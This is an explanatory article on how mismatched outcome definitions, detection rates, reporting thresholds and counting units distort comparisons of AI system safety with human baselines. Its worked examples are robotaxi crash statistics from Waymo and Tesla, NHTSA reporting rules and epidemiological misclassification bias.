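# Mismatched outcome definitions in comparisons of AI safety with human baselines

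## What does a claim that an AI system is safer than humans compare?

A claim that an AI system is "safer than humans" compares the system's rate of accidents or errors at a task with the human baseline, which is the rate for people. Companies, researchers and regulators make such comparisons for self-driving cars, for medical software that reads scans or writes up consultations, and for classifiers that social media platforms use to remove posts that break their rules. The difficulty is that one organisation usually records the AI system's accidents or errors and another records the humans', and the two seldom notice, define and report them in the same way.

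### The parts of the comparison

For example, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared driverless robotaxis run by the US company Waymo with human drivers in the same urban areas between 2021 and 2024, excluding freeways.

They began with an outcome definition, the rule that says which events count as a bad outcome. For human drivers it was a crash in the police records; for Waymo it was a crash that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The count came to 64 for Waymo and 900,509 for the humans, with each vehicle in a collision counting once. Exposure is the amount of activity in which events could occur, in this case miles driven: about 50 million for Waymo and 222 billion for everybody else. Dividing count by exposure gives 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, and the second figure is the human baseline. One more division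 gives the rate ratio:

rate ratio = AI event rate ÷ human event rate = 1.28 ÷ 4.06 ≈ 0.32

A rate ratio below 1 favours the AI system, and a ratio of 0.32 means its rate is 68% lower. Teoh and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. The interval accounts for chance, which matters with only 64 crashes on one side, but not for differences in what the two sets of records contain. The calculation is the same in other settings, where the exposure might be patients seen in a hospital or posts reviewed on a platform.

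### From an event to a count

Several things have to happen before a bad event turns up in the count.

1. The event occurs.
2. Somebody, or some instrument, notices it. This is detection.
3. The event meets the outcome definition.
4. Somebody reports it. The reporting threshold is the least severe event that people must report, or usually do.
5. An analyst removes duplicates and records that do not belong.
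6. The analyst divides what is left by exposure.

Steps 3 and 4 often happen in reverse order, because a company may report everything and leave researchers to decide later what qualifies. Under-reporting occurs when events that meet the definition never enter the record, either because they weren't detected or because they weren't reported.

Waymo's 64 crashes come from a much longer list of reports. Since 2021 the Standing General Order (SGO) of the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 such filings from all the operators of driverless cars. Many were duplicates, because General Motors, which owned the robotaxi company Cruise, filed its own report on every Cruise incident, and the contractor that supplied Waymo's test drivers did likewise. Removing the duplicates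 left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded 239 because they happened off the public road, a human was driving, or the event was barely a crash (a parking gate's arm hitting the car, for instance). They excluded two more that had no usable description. Of the remaining 736, they judged only 159 to be even possibly worth reporting to the police, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver in it. Counting filings instead of police-reportable crashes would give a total, across all companies, more than ten times too large. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a later and longer run of the same files and reduced 3,773 filings to 2,668 distinct incidents, of which 2,450 were in scope.

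Human drivers' crashes pass through the same steps, but many drop out earlier, before an analyst can see them. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) cites federal estimates that police never learn of about 60% of crashes that damage only property and 32% of those that cause nonfatal injuries. An analyst who removes crashes from the AI list can go back and review them, but the human list is already missing crashes that drivers settled by exchanging phone numbers and going home.

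Crashes can go undetected on the AI side too. A driverless car has many sensors and belongs to a fleet that its operator monitors. Driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human stays responsible, is mostly in privately owned cars, and according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. In 2024, two Fords using the company's BlueCruise assistance hit stationary vehicles, and people died in both crashes. Consumer Reports (2026), drawing on the federal investigation, told the regulator that Ford learned of one crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other after a month, when investigators contacted the company. The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, found that Ford's data link did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment.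 Ford might never have learned of a less serious crash that drew no social media attention or investigation.

The same outcome definition can cover different events for human-driven and automated cars. A human-driven car is usually towed because damage has stopped it, whereas a robotaxi may be towed because a light knock has disabled a sensor. In the federal files, Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other party's was, although the automated car was disproportionately the one standing still when the other hit it. Injuries have the opposite problem, because a robotaxi is often empty, so there are fewer people in it who could be hurt. Among crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, Jang found that somebody was hurt in 66% of the human ones and 28% of the driverless ones. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised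 the second figure to 44%, which closed about two-fifths of the gap.

Hospitals' incident reports can leave out much of the harm that patients experience. Federal inspectors read the files of 770 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, and found 299 harm events. They then asked the hospitals about 266 of them. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that 49% had never entered the hospitals' own reporting systems. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, staff often did not regard the event as harm or did not normally record that kind of event. A companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, examines 94 events that hospitals had captured. Rules required the hospitals to report 15 of these to outside authorities, and they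 reported 5. None of these figures is an error rate for doctors or nurses, because a harm event need not be anybody's mistake, but they show that a human baseline built from incident reports could be much too low.

### Who would notice, and who would have to report

Three invented cases make the differences easier to see.

A car pulling away from the kerb in San Francisco scrapes the bumper of a parked van and does $400 of damage. If the car is a robotaxi, its sensors register the contact, the operator reviews the data, and the company must file a federal report because its vehicle struck another one. A human driver may not feel the bump. The damage is below California's $1,000 threshold for a crash report, so the police will probably never hear of it. The van's owner finds the scrape in the morning and decides whether to file an insurance claim.

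Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she takes 5 milligrams of a drug, and an AI scribe, software that listens to the consultation and drafts the note, writes 50. The doctor has the first chance to notice the error when she checks the draft. If she corrects it and the software keeps both the draft and the signed version, a researcher can count the correction. If she had typed 50 herself and fixed it before saving, there would be no record of the error. If the error stays in the note, a pharmacist may query it or the patient may spot it in her records, whether the doctor or the software made it. As long as no harm follows, probably nobody has to report it to anyone outside the hospital.

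If a platform removes a museum's photograph of a nude statue as pornography, the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, entitles the museum to a statement of reasons. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) describes how these statements are automatically added to a public database. This happens whether a classifier or an employee made the decision. According to the European Commission, the platform must also publish the accuracy and error rate of its automated moderation, but this duty doesn't cover moderation by staff. Someone still has to establish that the removal was wrong. If the museum doesn't contest it, the wrongful removal looks the same in the database as a rightful one.

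### Why the records differ

AI systems produce records as they run. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, contrasts the continuous sensor record of a driverless car with the usual investigation of a human crash, which works backwards from the damage. New technology also attracts special duties and attention. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has an entry on the two Ford crashes, *NTSB Investigates Fatal Ford BlueCruise AI Crashes* (2026). The monitor would not have included the same collisions if the drivers had been steering without assistance.

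Records of human failure are older and were created for other purposes. Police record the crashes they are called to, and insurers record the losses people claim for. Hospital incident systems depend on staff taking the time to file reports, and complaints desks depend on people being angry enough to write. The contents of each archive depend on its original purpose and partly on local practice. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues note in their 2023 benchmark study that some Californian police agencies report only some of their damage-only crashes to the state, or none.

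A special duty to report does not make the AI side's records a fair test either. In its May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, NHTSA called its crash-reporting order an early-warning mechanism for finding defects and said that it had not designed the programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue more generally that a record can work well for monitoring and still not support a ranking. Even a complete log of a system's actions does not show which ones were mistakes, so a person has to identify them. An automated moderator's log shows that it removed a post, but DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* points out that counting such entries cannot reveal which removals were errors.

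### Mismatches in outcome, in exposure and in the humans compared

An outcome mismatch occurs when the two counts include different kinds of events, or different shares of the events that happened. Most of the cases above are outcome mismatches. The unit of counting can also cause one. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and studies of automated cars count vehicles. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024) report in *RAVE Checklist*, a set of recommendations for such studies, that the US human rate per vehicle is 1.8 times the rate per crash. Comparing an automated fleet's vehicle rate with a human crash rate therefore makes humans look nearly twice as safe as they would if both rates counted vehicles.

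A crash rate has an exposure mismatch when its crashes and its miles come from different sets of trips. The federal crash files contain no mileage, and Waymo is the only driverless operator that has published enough of its own for a serious comparison. Waymo publishes mileage only for trips with nobody in the driver's seat, but its crash filings also cover cars with a test driver on board. Teoh and colleagues found 89 possibly police-reportable Waymo crashes, of which 64 were driverless. Dividing all 89 by the driverless miles, instead of only the 64, would have raised Waymo's crash rate by 39%.

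The remaining mismatch is in who the humans were and what conditions they worked in. Averages for human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, and a specialist reading a scan sets a different baseline from a tired junior doctor. Tests of language models have the same weakness. What counts as *human-level* in these tests depends on the benchmark chosen and the people recruited, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), and those people are often a small convenience sample.

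Lin and colleagues divide the problem more finely. They distinguish a measure that misses the thing of interest from a process that captures events unevenly, and they treat deployment conditions separately. The coarser division makes it easier to trace a distorted ratio because it shows directly whether a count, a denominator, or the choice of baseline needs correcting.

Any of these mismatches can make either the AI system or the humans look safer than they are. Reports of trivial scrapes and precautionary tows make robotaxis look less safe, whereas empty seats lower their injury count and unnoticed crashes make driver assistance look safer. The direction of the bias from a single mismatch can also change over time. The Waymo researchers describe a driverless fleet in San Francisco whose early test areas had a lower human crash rate than the county as a whole, so a county-wide baseline would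 have made the cars look safer than they were. After the commercial launch, the fleet moved into denser districts where the human crash rate was more than 30% above the county's, and the same baseline would have made the human drivers look safer than they were.

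## How far can unequal detection and reporting change the result?

Mismatched records can even reverse a rate ratio, and how large the distortion is follows from some short arithmetic.

### From the true rate to the recorded rate

Suppose that a group of drivers, doctors or moderators has some true rate of bad events. The rate in the records will be:

recorded rate = true rate × probability of detection × probability of reporting + rate of wrongly included events

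The probability of reporting is the share of detected events that people report. If people notice 80% of events and report half of those, the record contains 40% of all events, which is the recording probability. Wrongly included events are counted even though they do not meet the outcome definition, such as a duplicate filing or, in a count of serious crashes, a tow for a failed sensor.

*Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) describes the standard statistical model of under-reporting. Events occur at random around an average rate λ, each has a probability p of being recorded, and the recorded count varies around λ × p. The count alone gives only this product, so estimating λ and p separately requires evidence from outside the record. For example, a recorded rate of 1.6 per million miles is equally consistent with a true rate of 4 and a recording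 probability of 40%, or a true rate of 2 and a recording probability of 80%.

If there are no wrongly included events, dividing the AI system's recorded rate by the human one gives:

observed ratio = true ratio × (AI recording probability ÷ human recording probability)

If an AI system has 2 crashes per million miles and human drivers have 4, the true rate ratio is 0.5. Suppose the operator records all of the AI system's crashes, but the human data include only 40% of human drivers' crashes, which is roughly the share of damage-only crashes that US police hear about. The observed AI rate is still 2, but the observed human rate falls to 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. The observed ratio is then 2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25, so the AI system appears to crash 25% more often than human drivers when it actually crashes half as often.

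If the human records had contained 75% of crashes, the ratio would have been 0.67, which still favours the AI system but understates its advantage. At 50%, the two would have looked equal. The ranking reverses when the human recording probability divided by the AI system's falls below the true ratio, so it takes a larger recording gap to hide a larger advantage. The same arithmetic gives a rough check on published results, such as the ratio of 0.32 that Teoh and colleagues observed for Waymo. If Waymo's cars and the human drivers had been equally safe, Waymo's crashes must have been counted only about a third as often as human crashes. The known gap is in the opposite direction, because police often miss human crashes.

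### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Epidemiologists have worked on this problem for decades, because doctors may detect illness more often in one of the groups they compare than in another. *Information bias*, a methods chapter from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency (IARC), distinguishes two kinds of outcome misclassification. It is non-differential when the probability of error is the same in both groups, and differential when the records are more accurate for one group than for the other. For instance, women who work night shifts may go for breast cancer screening less often. Doctors would then miss or delay more of their diagnoses, and night work would look safer than it is.

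When both groups lose the same share of events, the loss cancels out of the ratio. In *Example of Misclassification Bias*, Martin starts with a true risk ratio of 2.0 and supposes that a study finds only 70% of the cases in each group. The measured ratio is still 2.0. In the driving example, if the AI records had also contained only 40% of crashes, the recorded rates would have been 0.8 and 1.6, and the ratio would have stayed at 0.5. Both rates would have been far too low, which matters when estimating the number of crashes.

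Even a small difference in detection can bias the result. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated a case in which tests found 97.5% of infections among vaccinated people and 92.5% among the unvaccinated. The median estimate of the odds ratio, a measure similar to the rate ratio, was 9% too high. Swapping the two percentages made it 4% too low. The difference between what police and robotaxi operators record is much larger than five percentage points.

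Wrongly included events distort the ratio between two groups' rates even when both groups have the same number of them. If one spurious crash per million miles enters each record, true rates of 2 and 4 become 3 and 5, and the ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Equal additions always move the ratio towards 1, and they move it further when the true event is rare. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* considers a test that finds 70% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. If 10% of people have the disease, the test correctly flags 7% of everyone tested and wrongly flags 9%, so more than half of the recorded cases are false. In two groups where 2% and 1% are ill, the same test would record 11.2% and 10.6%, so the group with twice the risk would appear to have a risk only 6% higher.

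Even when both groups are treated alike, their crashes may not be equally likely to be recorded. Suppose that the records contain 90% of serious crashes and 20% of minor ones, whoever was driving. Human drivers have 1 serious and 3 minor crashes per million miles, and the AI system has 0.2 serious and 1.8 minor. The true ratio for all crashes is 0.5. But the recorded rates are 1.5 and 0.54, a ratio of 0.36, because minor crashes, which are recorded less often, make up a larger share of the AI system's total. van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, describe a similar effect when researchers sort a continuous measurement into categories, which can turn non-differential error into differential error. They advise caution about claiming to know even the direction of a bias without a supporting calculation.

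### Hospitals that look harder for blood clots

Surveillance bias is differential misclassification that arises because one group looks harder for the event than another. A well-documented case concerns venous thromboembolism, a known danger after surgery in which a blood clot forms in a vein and may travel to the lungs. *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) examined US hospitals' rates of the condition when those rates were public and about to affect the hospitals' pay.

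One study used Medicare claims for 954,926 surgical patients discharged from 2,786 hospitals after one of 11 major operations, and grouped the hospitals into quarters by how often they ordered scans that can reveal a clot. The quarter that scanned least did 32 scans per 1,000 discharges, and the quarter that scanned most did 167, about five times as many. After adjustment for the patients' risk, the rate of recorded clots rose with each quarter, from 5.0 per 1,000 discharges in the lowest to 13.5 in the highest, a 2.7-fold difference.

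Hospitals might also scan more because their patients really do have more clots. The risk adjustment was meant to account for this, but it relied on administrative data, and *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates* (2014), a follow-up study, acknowledged that critics had questioned it for this reason. Bilimoria and colleagues also scored hospitals on size, accreditations and participation in quality programmes. The top quarter gave preventive treatment slightly more often than the bottom quarter (95.5% against 93.3%) but recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8). Big hospitals may well get sicker patients, so scanning need not explain the whole gap. Still, patients who chose a hospital by its published clot rate would have tended to avoid the ones that did more to prevent clots.

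The operator of a robotaxi fleet, with sensors on every car, is in much the same position as the hospitals that scan most.

### Where the threshold falls

A ratio can also mislead when both records are complete. Suppose that cars driven by an AI system and by people are equally safe. Each group has 1.5 tow-away crashes per million miles, and an airbag deploys in a third of these, or 0.5 per million miles. If an analyst counts only airbag crashes for the AI system but all tow-away crashes for the humans, the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.33, and the AI system looks three times as safe. According to Reuters (2026), Tesla made this comparison for its driver assistance and inflated its safety claim threefold.

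The size of such an error depends on how many events fall between the two thresholds. Scanlon and colleagues calculated human crash rates, counted in crashed vehicles, at several levels of severity for cars and light trucks on US surface streets in 2022.

| Outcome | Rate per million miles |
|---|---|
| Any damage or injury, including estimated unreported crashes | 8.9 or 19.8 |
| Police-reported | 4.1 |
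| Tow-away | 1.8 |
| Any reported injury | 1.2 |
| Airbag deployment | 0.97 |
| Suspected serious injury or death | 0.11 |
| Death | 0.018 |

In these figures, tow-aways outnumber airbag crashes by 1.8 to 1 rather than 3 to 1, so confusing the two would distort the comparison less than in the invented example. Comparing all of an AI system's crashes, however minor, with only police-reported human crashes would distort it more, making an equally safe system look 2.2 to 4.8 times as dangerous. That range is wide because the top row has two estimates based on different studies of unreported crashes, and the studies had no clear lower limit on what counted as damage.

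Small changes in a severity threshold matter most when minor events far outnumber serious ones, as they do among crashes. Morando (2025), in *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes*, modelled rear-end collisions that injured nobody, measuring severity by the change in a vehicle's speed on impact. In the model, the number of crashes falls exponentially as severity rises, while the chance of a crash entering the federal sample rises along an S-shaped curve. The mildest crashes, which are the most common, are therefore the most likely to be missing. Morando estimated that about 77% of cases were missing, but this figure still needs to be checked against outside data. With an exponential curve, raising the threshold by half the average speed change removes 39% of the crashes above it. If only one side's threshold moved by that much, the ratio of the two crash rates would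 change by a factor of 1.65. Death counts are much less vulnerable to this problem because nobody has to judge how severe a death was before counting it.

Jang shows how much the incident count for driverless and supervised automated cars depends on the choice of threshold. Of 828 incidents between 2021 and 2024, 295 were at least possibly worth reporting to the police, and 230 clearly were. Counting only incidents with an injury, an airbag deployment or any tow gave 243. Counting tows only of the other party's vehicle cut that to 119, and ignoring tows altogether cut it to 103, about an eighth of all the incidents.

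The tows also changed which kinds of crash looked typical of driverless cars. With every tow included, reversing crashes made up 10.3 times the share of driverless crashes that they did of human crashes. When Jang counted only tows of the other party's vehicle, no reversing crashes remained, because all of them had qualified through a tow of the automated car. Same-direction sideswipes fell from 2.2 times the human share to 0.34 times. These figures compare shares of crashes, not crash rates, but wrongly included events can reverse a rate ratio in the same way.

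Events can drop out of the count even after a company has reported them. Jang had a language model read the companies' written accounts and judge which crashes a reasonable person would report to the police. The model judged 20 of 112 airbag crashes not reportable because the accounts never mentioned the airbag. Any such step multiplies the recording probability by another fraction.

### Crashes, crashed vehicles and errors

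Suppose two cars each drive a million miles and then hit each other. Counting crashes gives one in two million vehicle miles, or 0.5 per million, although each driver has crashed once in a million miles. Mileage statistics add up the miles of every vehicle, so the matching count is the number of vehicles that crashed.

US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, across 3.2 trillion miles of driving. From these figures, Scanlon and colleagues calculate a human rate of 3.29 crashed vehicles per million miles. Counting crashes instead gives about 1.86 per million miles, so the crashed-vehicle rate is nearly twice the crash rate. They found five earlier publications that had compared an automated fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate.

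In medicine and moderation, the corresponding choice is between counting errors and counting cases with at least one error. Imagine 100 clinical notes drafted by software and 100 written by doctors. The software makes 40 errors, all in 10 notes. The doctors make 30 errors, each in a different note. The software makes 1.33 times as many errors per note as the doctors, but produces only a third as many notes with an error. Both calculations are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether a single error is enough to spoil a note or each further error adds to the harm.

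Counting cases also shrinks differences when errors are common. If errors fall at random, 86% of notes have at least one when the average is two per note, and 63% do when the average is one. The software that makes twice as many errors then has only 1.37 times as many faulty notes, because further errors in a faulty note don't add to the count.

### More data and the wrong answer

EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, notes in its *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* that a larger study reduces random error, but systematic error would remain even in an infinitely large one. Van Smeden and colleagues list the belief that a large enough study overcomes such error among their five myths about measurement error. When measurements are unreliable, a sample 50 times larger or more may restore the lost precision, but the estimate will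 still settle on the wrong value. Lin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI systems in use, arguing that extra data improve an evaluation only if they reduce uncertainty about how the observations relate to the claim.

The example with true rates of 2 and 4 makes this concrete. The true ratio is 0.5, all the AI crashes are in the record, and only 40% of the human ones are. If each side records exactly the number of crashes one would expect, the usual approximation gives these intervals:

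| Miles driven by each side | AI crashes in the record | Human crashes in the record | Observed ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 10 | 8 | 1.25 | 0.49 to 3.17 |
| 50 million | 100 | 80 | 1.25 | 0.93 to 1.68 |
| 500 million | 1,000 | 800 | 1.25 | 1.14 to 1.37 |

At 5 million miles, the interval is just wide enough to include the true value. At 50 million, it excludes the true value, but an analyst would still find no clear difference. At 500 million, the analyst would find a statistically significant difference and conclude that the safer system was more dangerous.

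## What counts as a crash for a driverless car and for a human driver?

In the United States, a driverless car's crash enters federal data when the company responsible for the car learns of it and reports it under the Standing General Order (SGO). A human driver's crash usually enters the statistics only if the police write a report. SGO reports include much lighter contact than police reports do, and comparisons that ignored this difference have made driverless cars look several times as dangerous as human drivers.

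### What companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. The agency has used this definition since 2021. A car can count as involved without touching anything if someone alleges that its braking or steering contributed to a collision between others. The company's duty to report begins when it hears of the crash from any source, such as a customer complaint or a news story, even if it has not verified the facts. The automated system only needs to have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. A company that fails to report risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

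Until June 2025, companies had to report every crash of a driverless car on a public road, even if it only scratched a bumper. An amendment that took effect that month added a damage threshold. Companies must still report within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle needs a tow. Lesser crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that sum, a company has to report a crash only if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object.

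The rule change mainly affects crashes in which another driver hits a driverless car and does less than $1,000 of damage, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies had to report these crashes under the old rules but no longer do. A company could therefore file fewer reports from the summer of 2025 even if its cars drove exactly as before, so a drop in reports after that date is weak evidence that the cars improved.

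NHTSA reviewed the order again in 2026 and did not change the reporting rules. It explained in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it had set the new limits to filter out many crashes in which a stationary car was hit, because reports of minor "fender benders" had seldom helped its investigations. It expects about 5,400 crash reports a year on automated cars under the current rules. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, so the definition could change again.

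Some commenters on the 2026 review wanted companies to report mileage too. NHTSA declined, saying this would change the programme's focus and add to its burden. Because companies do not have to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, NHTSA warns on its data page that it has not adjusted the crash counts for exposure. It also warns that a company with good telemetry may report more crashes than a rival only because it learns about more of its crashes. The order's purpose is to find defects, and a single alarming crash can be enough for that.

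Companies testing automated cars on California's public roads reported their miles and their "disengagements", the occasions when the automated system stopped driving and a person took over, according to Lin and colleagues. A disengagement has no human equivalent, because an ordinary driver has nobody to hand the car to. The reports also left out driving in other states and on private roads, and different rules applied to commercial services. California has since adopted broader safety reporting. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which published the robotaxi comparison by Teoh and colleagues, says the patchwork of state and federal data makes accurate comparisons difficult, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

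### How a human driver's crash reaches the record

States set their own damage thresholds for reporting human drivers' crashes. California's threshold is the same as the amended SGO's, but private drivers often ignore the duty to report and have no compliance department to remind them. California's police must report injury crashes to the state database but need not report damage-only crashes, which helps explain why their reporting of damage-only crashes is so uneven.

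Police miss 60% of damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes, according to federal estimates based on police data, insurance claims and a national telephone survey. To correct for the missing crashes, analysts multiply the number of recorded damage-only crashes by 2.5 and injury crashes by about 1.5. This correction produces the lower of Scanlon and colleagues' two US rates for crashes with any damage or injury, 8.9 crashed vehicles per million miles.

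The higher rate, 19.8, rests on an earlier, smaller study of cars fitted with cameras and sensors. It estimated that 84% of damage-only crashes were missing from the records, which means multiplying the recorded number by more than six. The study tried to count only crashes that drivers should have reported, whereas the 60% also covers crashes too minor to need a report. One would expect the narrower definition to produce the lower figure, so the estimates probably disagree by more than they appear to, and the human rate of minor crashes is not known to within a factor of two.

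### Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues tried to match the two kinds of record at three levels of severity. They all worked for Waymo, but they took the crashes from the public SGO files. Their preprint covers 7.14 million miles up to October 2023, with 5.34 million in Phoenix, 1.76 million in San Francisco and about 47,000 in Los Angeles.

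They left out crashes with a test driver at the wheel, because they had mileage only for driverless trips. They also left out two collisions that a Waymo had allegedly helped to cause without being hit, since police data on human drivers include only vehicles involved in the impact. For the comparisons with police data, they dropped ten more collisions in which the Waymo was parked. The human figures came from the same three counties, covered passenger vehicles on surface streets, and were weighted by each county's share of Waymo's mileage.

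| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury, human rate adjusted for under-reporting | 0.41 | 2.80 | 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.49 |
| Any reported injury, no adjustment | 0.41 | 1.91 | 0.22 | 0.03 to 0.71 |
| Police-reported | 2.1 | 4.68 | 0.45 | 0.23 to 0.78 |
| Any damage or injury, human rate adjusted | 8.8 | 9.67 | 0.91 | 0.67 to 1.20 |

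The police-reported comparison is fairly clear because police in the same places decided what to record for both kinds of driver. The researchers counted crashes that Waymo marked as under police investigation, which it does only when officers indicate that they will file a report. A company may call the police more readily than a private driver would, which would make Waymo look worse. The correction for under-reporting is smaller for injuries than for damage, and Waymo does better on injuries with or without it.

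However, these results are based on only 15 police-reported crashes and three crashes with an injury. When Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's injury rate with the unadjusted national average instead of the local one, the ratio was 0.35 and the interval extended up to 1.13, so chance could have explained the difference.

The comparison of crashes with any damage or injury was much less conclusive, although it had much more data, with 63 Waymo crashes. The overall ratio of 0.91 combines a Phoenix ratio of 0.65, in Waymo's favour, with a San Francisco ratio of 1.57, in favour of the human drivers. The upper end of Phoenix's interval was just below 1, and San Francisco's interval ran from 0.99 to 2.37.

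Changing the human benchmark greatly changed the San Francisco result. Researchers at the University of Michigan had recorded human ride-hailing drivers in the city with instruments in their cars and found 64.9 crashes per million miles. Because that study might have included parked cars, Kusano and colleagues put the parked Waymos back in, which raised Waymo's rate from 16.5 to 19.4, or 0.30 times the human rate. Another study used figures that ride-hailing companies had to give a Californian regulator. It found 15.5 crashes per million miles for human drivers in 2020 and 14.1 for Waymo in a later period, which is only 9% lower. The regulator's rules did not make clear how minor a crash had to be before the companies could leave it out.

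The human rate for minor crashes in San Francisco is 10.5, 15.5 or 64.9 per million miles, depending on the source. The highest figure is probably too high for a comparison with driverless cars, because the instrumented-car studies also counted some kerb strikes and drifts off the road that did no damage. The SGO would not require these incidents to be reported.

The lowest figure is probably too low. It starts from police data and applies the national estimate of missing crashes, which may not fit California. In those data, 68% of San Francisco's crashed vehicles were in crashes with a reported injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Crowded streets with many pedestrians could explain some of the gap, as could police forces not passing on reports of damage-only crashes. If San Francisco really had as many damage-only crashes per injury crash as Phoenix, the adjusted human rate would be roughly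 30 instead of 10.5, and Waymo's ratio would fall from 1.57 to about 0.54.

Kusano and colleagues also tested how much the result depended on very light contact. They reconstructed the crashes and removed those in which neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph, which left 32 of the 63. Waymo's overall rate fell from 8.8 to 4.5, and the ratio fell from 0.91 to 0.46, with an interval of 0.30 to 0.68. In San Francisco the ratio fell from 1.57 to 0.76, but its interval still included 1. Waymo's rate was significantly lower in every other comparison.

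This tells us more about the effect of the crash definition than about the safety of the cars. The researchers could remove the lightest impacts from Waymo's data because its sensors had recorded them. They could not do the same for the human drivers, so any light impacts in the human benchmark stayed in, which biases the second comparison in Waymo's favour. Nobody can say by how much, because the police data, insurance claims and telephone survey have no common lower limit. Kusano and colleagues presented the exclusion as a sensitivity test and concluded that the evidence on minor crashes would remain inconclusive until there was a human benchmark with a definite threshold.

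### How Waymo came to look four times as dangerous

The same mismatch had already made Waymo look much worse than human drivers. *Assessing Readiness of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a paper by the robotics researcher Missy Cummings for a 2024 transport research conference, compared SGO crashes in California from 2021 and 2022 with a national rate of police-reported crashes. According to Kusano and colleagues, she concluded that Waymo's crash rate was four times the human rate and that the difference was statistically significant.

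Waymo's researchers replied that she had compared crashes that caused any damage with crashes serious enough for a police report. They added that she had not accounted for crashes that human drivers never report, and had combined driverless trips with trips that had a test driver aboard.

The rates in their study show how much each of the first two choices matters. Waymo had 16.5 crashes of any severity per million driverless miles in San Francisco, 4.0 times the national police-reported rate of 4.1 for human drivers on surface streets. Human drivers in San Francisco have more police-reported crashes than the national average, at 5.86 per million miles, and using this local rate lowers the ratio to 2.8. Adding estimated unreported crashes to the local rate lowers it to 1.57. Waymo had only three police-reported crashes in the city, and comparing those with the local police-reported rate gives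 a ratio of 0.29.

Waymo's objection to the fourfold figure is sound, because its cars' crashes and human drivers' crashes were counted by different standards. Waymo's cars may still have had more minor crashes than San Francisco's human drivers in that period. The best estimate after the corrections was 57% more, though the human benchmark it used is not considered very reliable.

### Tesla's robotaxis and the fourfold and eightfold claims

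Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reported an estimate by the website Electrek that the fleet was crashing once every 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes in about 800,000 paid miles. *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) compared this with two figures for human drivers. It put the robotaxis’ crash rate at four times the human rate if people crash once every 229,000 miles, and about eight times if they crash once every 500,000 miles.

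The 500,000-mile figure includes only police-reported crashes, as TechSpot noted when it covered an earlier version of the claim. It also seems to count collisions instead of crashed vehicles. Scanlon and colleagues' national total amounts to one police-reported collision per 540,000 vehicle miles, or one crashed vehicle per 304,000. Robotaxi fleets count crashed vehicles, so the eightfold claim compares different units as well as crashes of different severity. After allowing for unreported crashes, TechSpot gave one crash every 200,000 miles as a more realistic human figure, which would reduce the ratio to 3.5.

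The 229,000-mile figure is Tesla's estimate, and nobody counted the "minor collisions" it covers among US drivers in general. It looks like a better match because of that label and because Tesla published it beside its claims for supervised driving. Tesla first calculated the rate of major collisions by taking a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow, and dividing national mileage by the number of vehicles in them. It then assumed that the ratio of minor to major collisions was the same among all US drivers as in Teslas that people drive manually. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* gives the major figure as one per 699,000 miles, so the calculation assumes about three collisions at the minor level for each major one.

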